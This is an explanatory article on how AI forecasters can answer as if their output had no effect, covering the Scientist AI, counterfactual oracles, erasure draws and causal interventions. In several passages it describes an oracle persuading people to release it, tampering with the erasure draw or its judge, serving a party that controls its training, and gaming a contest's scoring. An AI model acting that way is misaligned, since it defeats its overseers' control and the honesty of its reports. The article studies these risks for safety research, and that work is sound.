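# What stands in for a predictor's answer when it must answer as if it had no effect

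## Why must something take the place of a removed answer?

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts when people act on it. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. One proposed remedy for AI systems that answer questions about the future is to have the system answer as if its output had no effect. The system then gives the probability of an event in an imagined world, and that world must contain something in place of the answer. People there might see a blank screen, leave a report unopened, or live in a history in which nobody built the system. The stand-in for the answer is the *null action*, and the imagined world that follows from it is the *baseline*. The same question can have different correct answers under different baselines.

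### The Scientist AI

The remedy is part of the plans for the Scientist AI, which LawZero is developing. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares the intended system to a scientist who reports explanatory theories, and contrasts it with an agent that changes the world to get what it wants.

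*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description. Its Predictor takes a context x and a true-or-false statement y, such as "it will rain in Montréal on a given day", and returns a probability, Q(y | x). The designers start from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world, for example with more weight on models that have short descriptions. They then reweight the models by how well each explains a fixed dataset of n observations, Dₙ. This gives a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), and training pushes Q towards it. Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody made a claim, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. By design, training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its released answers on the world. Later observations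 of those effects may enter a larger dataset for another training run, but only as ordinary records to be explained.

The Scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor and decides which of its answers to release. It can release an answer, withhold it, or check it with a guardrail first. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much a candidate output would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with abstaining. If the increase is above a set threshold, the system outputs a symbol for "no prediction" instead of the number. Only what the Scaffold releases reaches people and can change what they do.

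### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The idea is older than machine learning. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues list earlier names for it, including the self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology, reflexivity in economics and Goodhart's law in policy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces one version to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

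The warning of a bank run is self-fulfilling because it makes the run more likely. A forecast can also be self-defeating, making the event it predicts less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win an election. Some of that candidate's supporters stay at home, and the result is closer than the forecast implied.

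A system scored on outcomes can do well by choosing a forecast that makes itself true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with a bank run in which a newspaper prints an AI's forecast p and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A function like this, which gives the probability of an event for each answer that might be published, is called a *reaction map*. Here f(p) equals p when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Each of these is a *self-consistent answer*, or fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it and reacted. The newspaper could print 10% or 90% and be right either way, but the consequences for the bank would be very different.

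Suppose the forecaster receives a quadratic score, which is twice the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. This is a proper scoring rule: as long as forecasts have no effect on events, a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes. With the reaction map above, the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.82 on average, while 0.6 scores only 0.52 because the outcome is then close to a coin toss. Announcing the run as certain makes its probability about 0.95 and has the highest expected score, about 0.89, while no low forecast has an expected score above about 0.84. The rule therefore gives the highest expected score to a forecast that is slightly wrong and ruinous for the bank.

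The difficulty does not depend on the particular curve in this toy example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction maps have only one self-consistent answer, and a different answer has a higher expected score. When a question has two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring answer as close as they like to a self-consistent one, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a self-consistent answer can be a bad one to publish, as 0.9 is in the bank's case.

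*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry to large AI systems. A model that maximises only the accuracy of its present prediction still has an incentive to pick an answer that leads to a stable, easily predicted world, which may not be good for the people in it. Whether a trained model would behave this way is uncertain. The paper notes that a model trained on historical data has never influenced that data with its own predictions, so training doesn't reward it for taking its influence into account. Training doesn't penalise it for this either.

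The Scientist AI's training process is supposed to remove the incentive, because it uses no score that depends on the effects of released answers. But if several answers would each be correct once released, an accurate Predictor still has no factual ground for preferring one. Fornasiere and colleagues write more generally that an estimator risks systematic error if it ignores its influence, but may have a reason to select answers that come true if it takes that influence into account.

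Suppose a health ministry asks a Scientist AI every Monday whether the city's hospital beds will run out within 30 days. If the answer is alarming, officials postpone planned operations, call in staff and open spare wards, and the beds may then last. If the answer is reassuring, they keep to the normal schedule. The ministry asks so that it can prevent the shortages it is warned about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same point about individual patients, where a timely prediction of a medical condition serves to prevent it. But when a warning works, the shortage that would have confirmed it never happens. The ministry may therefore also want to know how likely a shortage would be if the answer changed nothing.

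### The 2025 proposal

Such a question is a *counterfactual query*, which asks what would happen under a premise that need not be true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose using these queries with their Scientist AI in section 3.7.4 of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They would ask for the probability of a future event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for example "if the output is immediately deleted or if a predefined mitigating action is taken". They write that the premise only has to be internally consistent. The aim is to stop the AI from shaping events through its forecasts, and so to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies.

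The two illustrations describe different worlds. Suppose the ministry has decided in advance that on any Monday without a usable answer it will postpone all planned operations. This is a predefined mitigating action. If the output is deleted and nothing else happens, officials rely on admissions figures and hospital reports, and they may act late. If the ministry also takes the mitigating action, the postponed operations free up beds, so a shortage is less likely. Both probabilities can be correct, but an official who mistook the probability with the mitigating action for the one without it would think the city safer than it is.

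Both worlds nevertheless satisfy the requirement that the output has no influence. On the reaction map, this requirement means the curve is flat, so the probability of a shortage is the same whichever number the Predictor produces. But the requirement doesn't determine the curve's height. Whatever the number is, the ministry might always postpone operations, which makes the curve low, or always carry on as usual, which probably makes it higher. To get a probability, somebody has to specify what the ministry receives and does in place of the answer, or else leave the Predictor to make its own assumption about this.

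The premise takes other forms elsewhere in the same paper. In the outline of the research plan, Bengio and colleagues have the AI make predictions about a simulated world in which it "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world". In section 3.7.5, they stipulate in the query that the AI is "sandboxed or otherwise disconnected from the environment". They treat these phrasings as versions of one precaution, which is reasonable when the purpose is only to stop an answer from affecting whether it comes true. But the differences matter when somebody wants to use the resulting number, because a ministry that never had a forecasting system would probably have arranged its Mondays differently from one whose system has just lost its connection.

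The 2025 proposal uses a second instance of the Scientist AI, not the counterfactual number, to judge whether an answer is safe to publish. This instance assesses whether showing people the first one's answer might cause harm, but it doesn't change that answer. The proposal therefore considers the real effects of publication separately, after the Predictor has answered about a world without them.

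### Observing a missing answer and making it missing

Even when the null action is fully specified, a question about it can concern what happens if we *observe* that the answer is missing or what happens if we *intervene* to make it missing.

An observation gives information about its causes. Suppose an analyst learns only that the ministry received no answer last Monday. A power failure may have taken down both the system and the hospitals' power, or the guardrail may have withheld the answer because releasing it looked dangerous. Either explanation should change the analyst's estimate of a shortage, even though the blank screen itself did not change the number of free beds. The probability of a shortage given this observation is P(shortage | answer = blank).

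An intervention sets the variable from outside. In the imagined world the answer is blank by stipulation, so the blank is no evidence of power failures or dangerous answers. The probabilities of events before the answer stay the same, but those of later events may change, because officials still face a blank screen and have to decide what to do. Statisticians write the probability of a shortage under this intervention as P(shortage | do(answer = blank)). The do() removes the link between the answer and its usual causes but keeps the links from the answer to its effects.

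*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Bengio and colleagues cite for their 2025 proposal, shows how much the difference can matter. It considers asking a predictive model to condition on a world in which people ignore its output. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that the most likely explanation is that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Its predictions would then describe that world. The paper's preferred way to make an ignored output less suspicious is to let a random draw decide whether it is ignored, an idea used in the randomised erasure design. The paper remains generally pessimistic about conditioning on an ignored output.

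The wording of section 3.7.4 suggests that the Predictor treats a query's premise as an observation. Bengio and colleagues warn there that if the premise contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number would count as correct. An intervention avoids this problem because it can set a variable to a value it would never take by itself, provided the causal model specifies what follows. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictive model as an intervention, and the 2026 Scientist AI design treats a released answer the same way.

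Intervention removes the misleading inference about causes, but it does not determine the null action, because whoever writes do(...) must still choose a variable and a value. They could set the answer to blank, the ministry's inbox to "unopened", or the date of the system's construction to "never".

### Four null actions

The ministry's Monday is a chain of events: LawZero builds the system, the ministry installs it and asks its question, the Predictor computes a number, the Scaffold releases it, the number arrives, an official reads it, and the ministry acts. Removing the answer breaks this chain somewhere, so for any null action we should ask where the break occurs and what people in the imagined world know about the answer they did not get. An official who sees a blank screen may treat it as a fault, a routine or a warning. The do() of the previous paragraphs stops the Predictor from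 inferring anything from the blank, but it doesn't stop the officials in the imagined world from doing so.

| Null action | Where the chain breaks | What the officials know |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Before the Scaffold releases anything | They expected an answer and none came, perhaps without a reason |
| Unread answer | Between the delivered answer and its reader | An answer exists, and nobody has opened it |
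| Erased answer | After the system has written the answer, before anyone can see it | The answer is gone; they may also know the rule that deleted it |
| System never existed | Before anyone built or installed the system | No answer is missing, because nobody expected one |

Only some of the 2025 wordings match a single entry in this list. Immediate deletion is an erased answer, although the proposal does not specify whether anyone knows of the deletion. An AI that does not exist matches the last row if it never existed, rather than disappearing on the Monday of the question. "Does not affect the rest of the world" is compatible with all four. A predefined mitigating action specifies what the ministry does but not what happened to the answer. The ministry could postpone its operations after a silence, an erasure or a report that nobody opened.

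## How can a system be made to answer as if its answer were erased?

Operators can erase some of a system's answers at random before anyone reads them, wait for the outcomes, and train the system on those cases alone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a design of this kind, called the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions.

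The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Operators could remove the danger by always switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer, but the oracle has no incentive to be accurate unless it is rewarded for accuracy. The design therefore rewards accuracy, but only when nobody reads the answer.

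### The reward

Suppose the ministry asks how many hospital beds will be free in 30 days. Call that number F and the oracle's answer o. Once the oracle has written o, a random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. The probability of E is small. If E does not occur, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do officials read the answer. If E occurs, no person ever sees o. An automated judge stores it, waits 30 days, reads the number of free beds from a source that the operators chose in advance, and gives a reward that depends on how close o came. The reward is

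R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. For a numerical quantity, this means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F.

Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the expected reward for an answer o is

𝔼[R | o] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E, o] + (1 − P(E)) · 0.

The draw does not depend on o, so P(E) multiplies every answer's expected score by the same amount and has no effect on which answer is best. Nor does F depend on o once E has occurred, because nobody has read o. The reaction map is flat. Now take the quadratic score S(F, o) = −(F − o)² and write m for 𝔼[F | E], the expected number of free beds given an erasure. Then

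𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (m − o)².

The variance does not depend on the answer, and the last term is zero when o = m and negative otherwise. The best answer is therefore o = 𝔼[F | E]. If F is 1 when the beds run out and 0 when they last, this expectation is the probability of a shortage given an erasure.

The result holds for a family of scoring rules. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives a rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Its expected value is the height, at m, of the tangent to g at o. This tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

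Armstrong and O'Rourke also cover questions such as which hospital will fill up first. The oracle names a hospital and gives a probability, and the judge scores that probability against whether the named hospital did fill up first. Whichever hospital the oracle names, it scores best by giving the true probability given E. If that probability is o, the expected score is g(o). If g is increasing, the oracle scores best by naming the hospital most likely to fill up first.

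An answer that would persuade officials to release the oracle now brings no reward. If officials read it, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero. If the draw erases it, the judge scores it as a forecast, and it is probably a bad one. This holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the judge or influence the draw. With the quadratic score above, every scored answer earns zero or less, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by preventing erasures.

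In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the draw erased the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the public saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which the prediction was erased. Its error fell to zero on those episodes, but not on published predictions.

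We should expect the remaining error from this design. Whenever the public reads a perfect forecast of the baseline profit, the actual profit exceeds the forecast by 30% of the baseline, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. The self-consistent forecast for the company above is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training never pushes the network towards 10.5, since it never uses the outcome of a published forecast.

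The judge must be able to score the answer without human help, which limits the questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the judge can read the result. The baseline also includes what people do after an erasure, so they must not, for example, put the same question to another oracle.

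### The cost of rare erasure

Each erasure deprives the ministry of an answer, which is a reason to keep P(E) low. But the oracle then learns slowly. If P(E) is 0.01, a thousand questions yield about ten scored answers. A ministry that asks once a week waits almost two years, on average, for each scored answer, and has a 59% chance of getting none in a given year. If P(E) is 0.2, a thousand questions yield about 200 scored answers, but officials get no answer in about one week out of five.

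Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot of the company experiment counts only erased episodes, with a marker every 500. At an erasure rate of 1%, the markers would be about 50,000 questions apart.

To get more from each erasure, a single draw can cover many questions. The reward is then I_E multiplied by the sum of all the scores. If the ministry asks about 40 hospitals every Monday, each erasure yields 40 scored answers. These give less information than 40 independent answers would, because a bad week for influenza affects every hospital at once.

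The zero rewards can also make training harder. In the formula, P(E) does not affect which answer is best, but at 0.01 it shrinks the difference in expected reward between a good answer and a bad one to a hundredth of its size. A participant in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* argues that a system trained on all these rewards would learn extremely slowly, and that the many zeros might mislead it so badly that it never learned the task. Another participant suggests skipping the training step whenever people read the answer, and the first agrees that this would solve the problem. Skipping those steps does not produce more scored answers, so participants also discuss training the system on other data before it goes into use and reserving the erasures for tracking later changes in the world.

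Another danger raised in the discussion comes early in training, when the system may still be trying answers more or less at random and people read nearly all of them. It might produce a message that persuades them to release it. The reply is that the chance of this happening at random is infinitesimal and that the reward doesn't make it more likely. That seems right for a system with no prior training, but it is less reassuring for one that has already learned from large amounts of human text how people persuade each other.

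### Prediction without a reward

The design does not need a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) gives a version for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence, after the researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this would be enough.

The system receives observations x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and makes a prediction pₙ of the next one. Sometimes the operators erase the prediction, and the system then receives a special message, e. Let h be the system's history so far, including its earlier predictions and any earlier erasure messages. The system must always give the best prediction of xₙ for the history h followed by e, whether or not the operators will erase that prediction.

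If no information about an erased prediction leaks out, then for any two predictions pₙ and p′ₙ

P(xₙ | h, e, pₙ) = P(xₙ | h, e, p′ₙ).

This is the flat reaction map again. Without e, the system would have to find a self-consistent prediction, and Armstrong points out that we have little idea what that prediction might be unless we understand the world very well. Including e removes the loop, so the prediction simply describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. Running the system with and without e gives a rough measure of how much a prediction influences events. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

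The system still has to learn what usually follows the message e, and it can learn this only from past erasures or from a good model of the world. Armstrong also describes a version with no message, in which a system with a causal model conditions on the erasure having happened. This is safe only if the erasure gives no information about the state of the world.

The same post extends the method to systems that act. Let b be a variable through which the designers want the system to have no influence, such as what officials read, and let â be a default action. The system then chooses the action a that maximises

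Σ_β P(b = β | â) · 𝔼[S(xₙ, a) | b = β, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values β of b. The probabilities of these values are the ones they would have under the default action, so the system gains nothing by changing them. The default action is a null action under another name, and the designer has to choose it. Armstrong also has to assume that every value of b that is possible under the default action is possible under the other actions too. Otherwise some of the expectations in the sum would have no meaning.

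### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this setup as a form of supervised learning. An erasure then means only that the operators have picked the current episode for training. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a correct answer, called a label, and training adjusts the system to bring its answers closer to the labels. For the ministry, the input might be all the hospital reports up to Monday, and the label might be whether the beds ran out.

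The system's answer must not influence the label, so the operators keep the answer in protected storage until they have the label. They also keep training the system while it is in use, so that it can adapt when conditions change. They pick the training episodes at random after the system has answered. Because the system cannot predict which episodes they will pick, it cannot answer differently on those than on the rest.

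*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict either the world as it will actually evolve or the world as it would evolve without the prediction. It matters that the erased episodes are real, because data from before the oracle existed cannot separate these two possibilities. In the company experiment, erased episodes can separate them, because a network that answered 10.5 for the company with a baseline profit of 6 would have a large error every time the draw erased that answer.

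Random selection does not make the system completely safe. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are safe and useful, calling it wrong or misleading. One reason it gives is that the system might predict a future in which a hostile party controls its training signal, and give answers that serve that party. Another is that training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question.

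In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objects that a physical machine computes the score, and that this machine is not causally independent of the oracle's predictions. Another commenter replies that ordinary training by gradient descent would not optimise for hacking the machine. The post's author then concludes that we need a system that minimises its error while treating the label as beyond its influence, even if it could in fact break out and change the label. The author calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wonders whether training could find it. This worry matters little for a network that predicts the profits of 26 companies, but it is a serious gap for Armstrong and O'Rourke, who assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

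Several oracles can also spoil each other's training. Suppose three banks each run a counterfactual oracle for the same stock market, and each uses its own random draw to decide when to erase a forecast. When one bank erases a forecast, investors are probably still reading the other two, so its oracle learns from a market that published forecasts have moved. If each bank erases 1% of its forecasts, only one in 10,000 of a bank's erasures coincides with erasures at both of the others. The commenter who raises this problem suggests that the banks share one random draw.

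### Erasure in the model only

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that erases answers only in its model of the world, so no real answers are lost. The oracle uses two models. The learning world represents the real situation, in which the system displays answers and records what happens. A machine-learning component uses these records to estimate how the world responds to whatever is on the screen. The planning world uses these estimates but replaces every displayed answer with a blank screen. The system works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world, then displays that answer in the real world, so the ministry gets an answer every Monday.

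A causal diagram shows why this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle as a twin network, with two copies of the world that share the same background conditions. People read the answer only in the copy that represents the actual world. The reward depends only on the other copy, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the actual world. Armstrong and O'Rourke obtain the unread copy by actually erasing some answers, whereas Holtman has the system compute it.

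The records contain no instances of a blank screen. If the ministry has received an answer every Monday for ten years, the system has to infer how officials would behave without one. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration, meaning actions a learning system takes to learn their effects. He also suggests using records of occasions when people received the answer to a different question. An official who has just read a forecast of staff absences may have learned nothing new about beds, but may still behave differently from one looking at a blank screen.

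### Observing a deletion and causing one

An even simpler method would be to add a sentence to the question, such as "the answer was deleted", without building a random draw or a planning world. But a predictor that treats this sentence as an observation will then try to infer why answers get deleted.

Suppose a crisis, perhaps a regional power failure, is under way on 5% of Mondays. The system's answer gets deleted with probability 0.2 during a crisis and 0.001 otherwise. In 100,000 Mondays there are on average 5,000 crises, with 1,000 deletions among them, and 95,000 other Mondays with 95 deletions. Of the 1,095 deletions, 1,000 happen during a crisis. So

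P(crisis | deleted) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

An intervention doesn't change earlier events, so P(crisis | do(deleted)) is still 0.05. A ministry that wants to know about a normal Monday without a forecast needs this number. If it gets P(crisis | deleted) instead, it will prepare for a disaster that seems likely because of how it worded the question.

A real random draw gives the right number without any do(). The draw is independent of the crisis, so learning that the draw erased the answer leaves the probability of a crisis at 0.05. This is why 𝔼[F | E] is harmless in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, even though it is an ordinary conditional expectation. The condition must be that the draw erased the answer, not just that the answer was deleted. Suppose the operators add a draw that erases 1% of answers, while accidental deletions continue as before. The probability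 of a deletion from either cause is 0.208 in a crisis and about 0.011 otherwise, so learning only that the answer was deleted still raises the probability of a crisis to about 0.50.

| What the predictor assumes | Probability of a crisis |
|---|---|
| "The answer was deleted", with accidental deletions only | 0.91 |
| "The answer was deleted", with accidental deletions and a 1% random draw | 0.50 |
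| "The random draw erased the answer" | 0.05 |
| do(deleted) | 0.05 |

The training data need the same care. If the judge also scores answers that a power failure erased, the oracle will learn from a sample with too many crises.

An intervention in a causal model requires no actual deletions, but its result is only as good as the model. A predictor that wrongly believes deletions cause crises, rather than the other way around, could fit the same records perfectly, because both models allow the same frequencies of crises with and without deletions. Yet for this predictor P(crisis | do(deleted)) is 0.91. Common sense rules out this mistake for power failures, but it may be less help in deciding whether a missing forecast causes hospital delays or is a symptom of them. Deleting answers at random would show which model is right, since crises would be no more common after those deletions than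 on other Mondays.

The distinction between intervention and evidence also matters for answers that people read. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) notes that an oracle might regard its report as the effect of earlier causes, such as its parameters, and that the report should then count as an intervention, not as evidence.

### Premises that the data rule out

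The probability of an outcome, assuming the system's answer is deleted, is defined even if the answer is never deleted, because when the system computes it, its data do not yet show whether anyone will delete the answer. Heitzig objects to questions that make this assumption, because anyone who reads the answer knows that it wasn't deleted. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, he argues, the answer describes the wrong world. His objection applies to using the probability as a forecast of what will happen after people read it.

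The 2025 Scientist AI proposal is concerned with premises that the training data contradict. Suppose the data establish beyond doubt that officials received last Monday's answer and opened spare wards because of it, and somebody asks how likely a shortage is given that this answer was deleted. By definition,

P(shortage | deleted) = P(shortage and deleted) / P(deleted).

If the data give the deletion a probability of zero, the conditional probability of a shortage given the deletion is zero divided by zero. That probability, q, must satisfy P(shortage and deleted) = q · P(deleted), which becomes 0 = q · 0 and holds for every q from 0 to 1. Training therefore has no basis for correcting any answer. This is also a safety problem for the Scientist AI, because its design relies on every question having one correct probability. If any number is acceptable, a hidden goal could determine which one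 the system gives.

Very unlikely premises cause similar trouble. Suppose the deletion has a probability of one in a million, and the system calculates the ratio from its own estimates. An error of half a millionth in the numerator then moves the answer by 50 percentage points. The 2025 proposal would therefore have the guardrail reject questions whose premise is impossible or has a probability below some small threshold. In the example above, the accidental deletions have a total probability of about 1.1%, so a threshold of 1% would only just let the question through. A random draw helps because the operators know how often it erases an answer and can set that rate above the threshold.

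Conditioning on an unlikely premise can also make strange explanations more probable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a powerful deceptive AI could arrange almost any observation that we might condition on. Suppose a predictor assigns a 0.1% probability to such an AI already existing, and assumes that the AI would certainly produce the observation. If the observation otherwise has a probability of 0.01%, the predictor should be about 91% confident that the AI exists. If the observation otherwise has a probability of 1%, the predictor should be about 9% confident. If the observation is a random draw that no AI can influence, the probability that the AI exists stays at 0.1%.

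Interventions avoid the division by zero, but a question about last Monday needs one more step because the data include the wards that officials opened after reading the answer. If the system deletes the answer but keeps those wards, it describes officials responding to a forecast they never saw. A twin network avoids this by modeling two copies of the world that share background conditions, such as the number of influenza cases. The system uses the records in the copy where officials read the answer to estimate these conditions. It then works out what officials would have done in the other copy, where the answer is deleted. This gives the question a definite answer, although nobody can check it against last Monday's events.

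## What do an unread answer and an erased answer leave in the world?

An unread answer and an erased one leave different things behind, even though nobody acts on the answer in either case. Somebody can still open an unread answer, leak it or feed it to a machine, and its owners may make plans assuming they can consult it. Some of the things left behind can affect whether the ministry's hospitals run out of beds.

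| What remains | Unread answer | Erased answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Officials know what they asked | Officials know what they asked |
| The computation | Logs and intermediate results may survive | Logs may survive unless somebody deletes them too |
| The record | Complete, and anyone with access can open it | None, unless a judge or a backup system keeps a copy |
| People's expectations | Officials may count on opening the report if they need it | Officials who know of the erasure may look for another forecast; others may count on a report that no longer exists |

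The question and the expectations can affect the event, but their effect is the same whatever number the system produced. If the ministry's question prompts hospital managers to check their wards, a shortage becomes less likely whether the hidden answer is 5% or 95%. This changes the height of the reaction map but leaves it flat. A surviving record or log can give the map a slope, because what people do after finding it depends on what it contains.

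A small chance of a leak tilts it only slightly. Take the company from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment that makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees the forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p after a published forecast of p. If a hidden forecast leaks with probability λ, the expected profit is

(1 − λ) · 6 + λ · (4.2 + 0.6p).

The self-consistent forecast is 6 without leaks, about 6.2 when λ is 0.1 and about 7.3 when λ is 0.5. The bank in the earlier example had three self-consistent answers when the newspaper always printed the forecast. If the forecast only leaks, and the probability of a run is otherwise fixed, the bank has just one as long as λ is below about 0.8.

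A more serious problem is that officials choose when to open an unread report. Suppose again that a crisis is under way on 5% of Mondays, and that officials open the report with probability 0.9 during a crisis and 0.1 otherwise. In 100,000 Mondays they leave it unread during 500 crises and on 85,500 other Mondays, so P(crisis | unread) is about 0.006. A predictor that treats "nobody opened the report" as an observation will therefore describe unusually calm weeks, whereas accidental deletions were evidence of a crisis. Treating it as an intervention instead keeps the probability at 0.05, but the imagined world then includes officials who leave a relevant forecast unopened during a crisis. Whoever writes the question has to decide why, perhaps because the officials forgot about it or because somebody locked the file.

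Being able to open the report can also change what officials do before any crisis. An official who counts on it may put off asking the hospitals for their own figures. If she knows the answer has been erased, she will probably call them right away. A shortage could then be more likely with an unread answer than with an erased one, even though nobody has learned the number in either case.

### An erased answer that a machine reads

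In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the automated judge keeps the "erased" answers so that it can score them. They are really unread answers, seen only by a machine. The judge scores them after the 30 days are over, so the score cannot change the bed count it is based on. It does change the answers that officials read in later months, which is the purpose of training.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a version in which the operators hide the prediction only until the question resolves. The ministry could then check old answers for itself. Opening an answer on day 31 cannot affect a shortage on day 20, but if the system had written a persuasive message instead of a forecast, people would now read it. A system that maximises only its current score gains nothing from this, because what readers do can no longer change that score, but a system that pursues longer-term goals might benefit.

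### Asking again

A ministry that loses an answer will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of two oracles' answers to the same question. The first oracle gives 𝔼[F | E₁], but the ministry wants 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome when both answers are erased. If the ministry responds to the first erasure by consulting the second oracle, the first oracle's answer describes a world in which officials probably read the second's.

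The company example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the draws erase 1% of answers and the second oracle forecasts a profit of 6. After the first erasure, the public reads the second forecast 99% of the time, and the profit is then 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. If the operators have a third oracle to ask when the draws erase both answers, the first oracle's best answer is about 8.9. If they keep asking until they get an answer they can read, every oracle's best answer is 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the erasures were supposed to avoid.

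*Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that operators will probably ask again in practice, perhaps in different words. It adds that the answers to different questions can be logically connected, so a released answer can reveal a hidden one. If a draw erases the forecast of free beds in the whole city, but officials still read the forecast for each hospital, they can add those up to get the city's total. A single draw for all related questions prevents this if the operators can tell which questions are related.

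The ministry's weekly routine has the same flaw. The answer it reads next Monday covers 23 of the 30 days in this Monday's question, so an erased answer describes a city that goes without a forecast for only a week. To get a baseline with no new forecast for the whole period, the ministry would also have to stop asking on the four Mondays after an erasure. It would then go without an answer on about 5 Mondays in every 104 if the erasure rate were 1%, and 5 in every 9 if it were 20%. The oracle could instead assume that the draws will erase all later answers too, but officials who have asked ten times without getting an answer are unlikely to behave normally.

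Some proposals deliberately have a question asked again after the oracle's answer is erased. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to oracles. In one entry, a person answers the original question after an erasure and may consult the oracle on subquestions. A program then scores the erased answer by how close it is to the person's. A commenter points out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for returning that same argument. The person would then copy it out, and the erased answer would match theirs perfectly.

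Giving a reward only when the draws have also erased the answers to all the subquestions would prevent this, but people would then have to answer all the subquestions themselves. If each question leads to three more, the tenth round alone has 59,049 subquestions.

### Questions that need a test

When people ask whether a medical treatment works, the oracle's answer depends on how often doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Suppose the treatment has an 80% chance of working, doctors test it after half of all erasures, and the judge counts an untested treatment as a failure. The best answer is then 0.4, the chance that doctors test the treatment and it works. The judge could skip the untested cases, which would make the best answer 0.8 again, but only if the decision to test is unrelated to whether the treatment works. If doctors test only treatments that look promising, the oracle never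 gets a score for the others.

People therefore have to commit in advance. *Contest* gives the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funders promise that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would beat other teams most consistently.

This can work for an ideal reward maximiser, because every team is equally likely to be picked. Learning from the scores would be much harder, because the two random picks include the recommended team only twice in a million erasures. If the judge can score a recommendation only in those cases, an erasure rate of 1% gives one scored recommendation per 50 million questions. Asking for a forecast of every team's performance would be more practical, since each erasure would then produce two scores.

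Keeping the promise can also be dangerous. If the ministry asks whether it can safely close two wards and the answer is erased, it has to close them without having read any warning. At an erasure rate of 1%, it runs one such test for every hundred questions on average and gets an answer to the other 99. That is worthwhile when the test would do little harm, but unacceptable when it involves a drug that might kill patients.

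Other questions need no special test. One contest entry has the oracle answer questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and scores it by the points it would have earned there. Even then, the judge must still be working after the event. Another entry has the oracle predict future newspaper articles, which could give early warning of disasters. The entrant notes that the oracle could not predict a disaster severe enough to disable its feedback, so it might give a false sense of security. If the worst bed shortages come with power failures that stop the judge, the oracle learns only from the milder shortages.

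### Attacks on the judge

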